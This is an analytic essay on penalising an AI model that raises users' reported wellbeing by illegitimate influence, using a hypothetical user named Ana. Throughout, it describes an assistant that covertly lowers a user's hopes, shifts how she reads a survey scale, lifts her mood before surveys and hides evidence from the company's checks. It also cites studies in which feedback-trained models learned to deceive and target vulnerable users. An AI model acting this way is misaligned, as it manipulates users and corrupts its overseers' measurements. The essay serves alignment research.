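On the simplest life-satisfaction theory, Ana's wellbeing is her evaluation of her life. A designer who holds this theory must assume that Ana has an evaluation apart from her survey answer. Otherwise the designer would have nothing to compare the answer with and couldn't penalise answer editing, even though Ana wrote 8 only to protect the assistant. A hedonist designer could do without this assumption, because she compares the report with how Ana's days feel. But she couldn't then tell answer editing, which a confidential survey would prevent, from a change in Ana's standards that left her days as they were. The assumption is modest, since Ana needn't have formed the evaluation before the survey arrived.

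Without a theory of wellbeing, the designer can't fill in the second half of the formula. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, list this among the main challenges of designing AI for wellbeing, and think the appropriate theory may vary with the context. Varying the theory seems sensible for deciding what to measure, since a sleep app should measure sleep. It doesn't help with Ana, because all five influences could happen in the same app.

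Some proposals list outcomes instead of naming a theory of wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues suggest reduced regret, sustained progress toward goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, and think that validated questionnaires make several of these useful training targets. An assistant that persuades Ana to stop wanting the job reduces her regret, so it succeeds by that measure, but only the letter to her friend improves a relationship. Deciding how much each outcome counts therefore means choosing between theories of wellbeing.

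*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) has the same difficulty. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to improve a person's true wellbeing over time, which they take to include both objective flourishing and preference satisfaction. They accept that nobody can observe true wellbeing directly, but they give no weights for cases where flourishing and satisfaction diverge, such as when Ana gives up on the friend.

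### Units and baselines

When the assistant helped to mend the friendship, Ana's average mood rose by 0.19 points and her life-satisfaction report by 3. A hedonist who subtracted one from the other would penalise the assistant by 2.8 points for the best thing it did, but the subtraction is meaningless because mood and life satisfaction have different units. Using the objective list with invented weights would give an equally meaningless penalty of 1.5.

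One solution is for the designer to pick a clear improvement, such as the mended friendship, stipulate that it is worth 3 points on every theory, and scale everything else to match. For the hedonist, the friendship's 92 point-hours of better mood then equal 3 points, so the single cheerful hour, at 3 point-hours, equals about 0.1. This substantial assumption depends on Ana's report being right about the friendship. If she was exaggerating, every other figure will be too high. Applying one exchange rate to all users also assumes that they use the scale in the same way.

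The designer needs a baseline to know how much of the rise to attribute to the assistant. If Ana's sister would have talked her out of wanting the job by June anyway, and Ana would have answered 7 as a result, the assistant raised her report by only 1 point.

Choosing a baseline also requires a view of what counts as ordinary influence. Every conversation about letting go of the job counts as influence if the baseline is no assistant, but the conversations changed nothing if the baseline is a sensible friend who would have said the same things. Kanwal and Tran let the choice depend on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational software. They admit that comparing people with how they would have been without any intervention works well for preventing manipulation but badly when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. An assistant that helps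 a man stop drinking takes him far from where he was heading, as he wanted.

Companies can estimate an average baseline by randomly giving some users a restricted assistant. This doesn't show what would have happened to Ana. A single user's answers also contain so much random error that a penalty based on each user's own rise in reported satisfaction would often be imposed or withheld because of chance.

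The comparison also becomes less informative as more people use the assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends earlier work on influencing a single user to whole populations, including the role of social connections. If the assistant has taught Ana's sister and colleagues to expect less of life, someone in the comparison group who has lunch with them will pick up some of their standards. The experiment would then show a small difference between the groups even though the assistant had changed people in both.

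### Which changes of mind to accept

A designer with no standard for acceptable change has to treat the assistant the same whether it lowers Ana's hopes openly or covertly. If the designer rewards both, the assistant gets as much reward for steering Ana without her knowledge as for arguing with her. If the designer penalises both, the penalty also covers the kind of help a good therapist gives.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a designer can't use scores alone to decide which influence to penalise. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Judged by his tastes at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total is positive from the third round. Most people will think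 the converted Bob's approval shouldn't count. But suppose Bob hates the idea of running, and after one miserable week comes to love it. The scores can be exactly the same, yet this influence seems fine. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal structure of such a case may not be enough to determine whether the influence was good.

Bob's case differs in how he came to change his mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which AI systems should follow, from illegitimate ones, which they might ignore, and argues that designers need to understand the mechanism of a change to tell them apart. A judgement someone reaches after considering all the information deserves more weight than one she reaches after she has stopped looking at part of it. The company's transcripts give it some evidence of the mechanism in Ana's case. In the covert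 version, they would show the assistant changing the subject whenever she mentioned the job.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied a similar standard to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users inaccurate beliefs, lead them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their values. The first two are close to what Sumner's authenticity condition excludes. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or it could pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment without changing her factual beliefs.

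The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, which Ana increasingly talks about. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a user valued beforehand or did afterwards. They also analysed conversations one at a time, so three months of small nudges could look harmless in each conversation. Ratings like theirs could help a company find conversations to investigate, but not decide how many points to subtract.

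### Two models of Ana

Even a designer who has a theory, a unit, a baseline and a standard can't calculate the penalty from the survey answers. If Ana's report is her evaluation, in points, plus any shift in how she reads the scale, two models fit her answers perfectly.

| | Evaluation, March | Evaluation, June | Scale shift by June | Report, March | Report, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
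| Model B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In model A her evaluation rose by 3 points, while in model B it stayed the same and she now writes 8 for what she used to call 5. The unrestricted life-satisfaction theory is used here because it is the simplest for this purpose.

1. A penalty that depends only on the reports is some function *f* of the pair (5, 8).
2. The pair is the same in both models, so *f* gives the same penalty in both.
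3. The correct penalty is 0 in model A and 3 in model B.
4. No number equals both 0 and 3, so *f* is wrong in at least one model. Whatever number it gives, it is wrong by at least 1.5 points in one of them.

Surveying more people doesn't help distinguish the two models. If both include the same kind of random error, they predict the same spread of answers even among a million users. Surveying Ana every week doesn't help either, because any series of answers fits one model in which her evaluation moved and another in which her scale did. The designer could assume that the scale never moves, but the assistant's remark that most people use 8 for an ordinary life may have moved it.

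A similar problem arises when a company trains a system on people's choices between options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which someone chooses whether to keep or replace an engine, at low or high mileage. The true value of keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. The survey estimates these values from the choices using the formula behind a common training method, direct preference optimisation, and obtains 0.24 and 0.30. The estimated gap between keeping and replacing is exactly right at each mileage, but keeping the engine wrongly appears more valuable at high mileage than at low. Similarly, a company could learn from Ana's choices which of two replies she preferred in March, and which of two she preferred in June, without learning whether she was better off in June than in March.

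To tell the two models of Ana apart, the designer needs evidence that depends on her evaluation but not on how she reads the scale, or the reverse. Examples are her interest in job adverts, her answer when asked whether she is more satisfied than in March, and her answers to calibration questions.

### Evidence that training can spoil

Other evidence helps only if it stays reliable once the company trains on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of how it can become unreliable. A system has three possible replies, and its reward combines how acceptable the reply really is with an irrelevant feature that people happen to score highly.

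| | Share of replies before training | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Reply 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Reply 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability, so a designer who checked it then would have good reason to approve it. But training favours the reply with the highest reward, which is the least acceptable of the three. Average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.4 if the system always gave that reply.

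In Ana's case, the rare reply might be a remark that changes both her survey answer and whatever the company uses to check it. If the company checks job adverts, for example, the assistant could discourage her from opening them while she still wants the job. Training could teach the assistant to do this, without any intent to deceive the company, just by favouring conversations after which people scored well on both measures.

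Experiments show that training on users' feedback can have this kind of result. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everybody else. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. Average scores are a poor safeguard against such targeting, because if an assistant raised the scores of 2% of users by 3 points without doing them any good, the average would rise by only 0.06.

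### What each influence is worth

Suppose the designer knows exactly what the assistant did. The following table divides the 3-point rise in Ana's report into credit and penalty under each theory. Each cell gives the rise in wellbeing first, then the penalty. The mended friendship counts as a 3-point rise in wellbeing under every theory, because the other cases are measured against it.

| What the assistant did | Life satisfaction | Life satisfaction, with authenticity | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
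|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer editing | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| Rescaling | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| Changed standards, openly | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 0.3 / 2.7 or 2.3 / 0.7 | 0 / 3 or 3 / 0 | 1.2 / 1.8 |
| Changed standards, covertly | 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0.3 / 2.7 or 2.3 / 0.7 | 0 / 3 or 3 / 0 | −0.4 / 3.4 |
| Mood lift | 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0.1 / 2.9 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
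| Changed life | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

Where a cell has two pairs, the verdict depends on a further question. A hedonist needs to know whether lowering Ana's hopes also ended her daily hour of brooding, which would raise the credit from 0.3 to 2.3. A desire theorist has to choose between judging both months by the same desires, which gives no credit, and judging each month by the desires Ana had at the time.

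The mood lift gets a credit of 3 under the unrestricted life-satisfaction theory, but this becomes 0 if only Ana's settled view counts. The credit of 0 under the theory with authenticity assumes that reminding Ana of the cheerful hour would bring her back to 5. The table leaves out very small benefits, such as the pleasure Ana might take in helping the assistant.

The theories agree about answer editing and rescaling, and they agree that mending the friendship helped her. They disagree most about changed standards, where the penalty ranges from 0 to 3.4. Training on reports would also be most likely to encourage changing her standards, since that is easier than mending a friendship.

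### Not rewarding some kinds of influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid these calculations by changing what a system earns reward for. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify how we want it to be and easy to make worse through deliberate action. Users' preferences are one of their examples. Their method rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

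Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent barges them into the river to get past. Their method instead treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. Barging then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way round.

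In Ana's case, the method would treat her standards, mood and reading of the scale as delicate. The company would train the assistant on the answer she would have given if the assistant had not affected any of the three. If the assistant covertly lowered her hopes, that answer would still be 5, and the assistant would get no reward. If it helped to mend the friendship, the answer would be 8 even by her old standards. Everything is measured in survey points, so the company needs no exchange rate, and nobody has to rank the standards Ana might have.

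The designer has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. An unrestricted life-satisfaction theorist wouldn't count Ana's standards as delicate. The method also gives no credit for therapy that works by changing how people judge their lives, because it has no standard for telling good changes from bad ones.

It also assumes that the designer can divide Ana into parts, knows how they affect each other, and can observe the delicate ones, which is hard for beliefs. For the baseline, Farquhar and colleagues say the designer can simulate a policy she trusts, predict how the delicate part usually changes, or keep it fixed at its present value. Keeping Ana's March standards is the easiest option, but it goes wrong if her sister changes them in May. Experiments can't identify what the method requires for effects more than one step ahead,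 so the company would need further assumptions or a simulation of Ana.

Removing the reward for an effect also doesn't prevent the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever a recommendation system shows them. Users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly than with ordinary training, and the system lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences a little. An assistant that got no reward for lowering Ana's hopes might still lower them by being consistently soothing.

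A related approach shortens the period over which a system earns reward. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent one step at a time on an overseer's approval, and uses the same kind of causal diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later steps. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing by spending the spring preparing Ana for the June survey. But it could still cheer her up within a single conversation, and the overseer would need a standard for deciding which replies to approve.

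### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences to use when a system can change them, a question that path-specific objectives leave out. They treat a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as part of the state that the system can affect. They define influence by comparing how the person's preferences change under the system with how they would change if it always did nothing. They acknowledge that this baseline may be hard to define in practice, and advise more caution where it is.

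They compare eight objectives and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. Several of these objectives correspond to positions on Ana's March and June desires.

- Judging each moment by the preferences she has then would reward the assistant for lowering her hopes. Suppose this annoys her at first, so that she would answer 4 for 30 days and 8 from then on, when she would otherwise have answered 5 throughout. The assistant loses 30 points and then gains 3 a day, so it comes out ahead after 40 days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change.
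- Judging everything by her final preferences removes even the initial cost. They think this resembles standard training on human preferences, since people rate replies after reading them.
- Judging by her initial preferences can lock them in. In their example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging Charlie's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when the training began.
- Judging by the preferences she would have had without the system gives up on helping her to change for the better.

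Their own proposal is to accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This works fairly well for Ana. Telling her about a vacancy passes the test, because it raises her life from 5 to 9 by her March desires and leaves it at 8 by her June ones. Lowering her hopes doesn't improve her life by either set of desires, and it fails the test if it makes her miss the vacancy. But therapy would fail the test for Charlie if he judged it worse than doing nothing by the preferences he starts with. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would often recommend it.

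Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. This is a fair point about friends and teachers, but it is less reassuring about a company's assistant because the company, unlike Ana's sister, can profit when Ana's survey score goes up.

Kanwal and Tran add limits on how a system may change people. One limit caps the gap between a person's preferences under the system and under the baseline, both at any moment and in total. This cap can't distinguish the open version of Ana's case from the covert one, because if the gap grows steadily to 3 points over 90 days, the total is about 135 point-days in both. A cap low enough to stop the covert version would also stop someone from helping a man find a new way of living after he has lost the use of his legs.

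They also require the person to endorse what happened, judged by her preferences at the end of the period. The covert version would pass this test, and it would also pass if someone simply asked Ana afterwards. Their rule that a system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences is more useful. If the assistant told Ana only about people who regretted taking jobs like the one she wanted, she would probably overestimate how common regret is. This would break the rule even if every story were true.

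### Three possible penalties

A narrow penalty would apply only to answer editing and rescaling. The theories agree about both, so the designer wouldn't have to choose a theory or settle which changes of standards are acceptable. This makes the narrow penalty the easiest to defend to users who disagree about what a good life is. The designer would still need a baseline and evidence about Ana's evaluation.

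The formula misses covertly lowered hopes, the cheerful hour before the survey and the forged messages, so training would favour these over the tricks it catches. It would also occasionally penalise something useful. For example, a user may privately think his life is an 8 but always answer 5 out of modesty. If the assistant tells him that the survey is confidential and that frank answers are more useful, his report may rise by 3 points while his wellbeing stays the same. The formula would then give a penalty of 3 for making his answer accurate. The designer could avoid this by penalising the gap between the report and the user's private evaluation instead of the rise in the report.

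A broad penalty would also apply to changed standards and mood lifts, so it would cover both versions of what the assistant did about the job and what it did in the hour before the survey. It would still miss the forged messages, because they change Ana's beliefs about her friend but not her standards. To cover them, the designer would have to extend the penalty to false beliefs.

Such a penalty can discourage much of the help people want from a conversation, because that help works by changing how they judge their lives or how they feel. If a woman believes that one failed exam proves she has wasted her life, a therapist would try to change her standard for a wasted life. If a man's wife has died, an assistant can't undo the loss and can console him only through his mood and, later, his expectations. If the penalty cancels the whole rise in his report, the assistant gets no reward for consoling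 him, and if the designer gives the penalty extra weight, the assistant gets a higher reward for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main point of a therapy chatbot.

A third penalty would depend on informed endorsement. The assistant would earn credit for changing how Ana judges her life only if she knew what it was doing and agreed to it while she still held her old standards. Anderson and colleagues describe a way to get this agreement. Users would choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them like a coach. It would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it. If Ana chose the coach, heard the case for letting go of the job and accepted it, the assistant would get the credit.

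This rule gives the most plausible verdicts on Ana, but partly because it tests for respect rather than wellbeing. Her agreement shows that the assistant respected her, but someone can freely agree to a change that does her no good. A hedonist would still want to know whether her days felt any better.

Relying on users' endorsement would also let through influence on people who trust the assistant too readily. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. Some users treated the assistant as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A thumbs-up is far from informed endorsement, but an assistant rewarded for endorsement would learn to obtain it, probably most easily from these users. People's later opinions are still informative when nobody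 has changed their standards. Some people in the same study regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Requiring endorsement would penalise help that people can't or won't agree to in advance. A man in the first week of grief may be unable to consider how he wants an assistant to change his outlook. Someone who is drinking heavily may refuse to talk about it and be glad, a year later, that a friend persisted. Cheering people up also often works less well if you announce it first.

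A designer could combine the rules by always penalising answer editing and rescaling, requiring people's agreement before the assistant tries to change their standards, and giving no training reward for a good mood just before a survey. That seems better than any one rule, and it lets the assistant comfort people without being rewarded or penalised for it. But the designer would still have to recognise each influence when it happened, using evidence that training might corrupt.

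### Measuring without training

The company could also keep asking Ana about her life but never train the assistant on her answers. The proof about the two models would still apply, so her 8 would be as ambiguous as before. But training would no longer favour remarks that change how people read the scale or lower their hopes, so we would have less reason to expect the errors to go in one direction. Calibration questions and later interviews would be more trustworthy for the same reason.

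This wouldn't stop the assistant from influencing reports by accident, as the recommendation simulation shows. The company would also be training on something else, probably users' approval, which brings back the problem that led Anderson and colleagues to propose long-term measures. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that wellbeing changes slowly while companies optimise AI systems quickly, so by the time Ana answers in June, the company may have replaced the version she talked to in April.

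The company would also need to be careful about using the answers to choose between versions of the assistant. Suppose it tests 20 versions that are equally good for people but differ by chance in how much they shift the average user's interpretation of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On average, the top version will score about 0.4 points higher than the rest because of rescaling alone. If the company builds the next 20 versions from that one and repeats the process, it is still training on the reports, only more slowly.

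The company could instead treat a rise in scores as a reason to investigate. Someone independent of the company could phone a few hundred users whose scores rose, with their permission, and ask what had changed since March. One user like Ana would say she and her friend are speaking again. Another would say she had decided the job wasn't worth the worry, and the interviewer could ask when she decided that and whether anyone had helped her decide.
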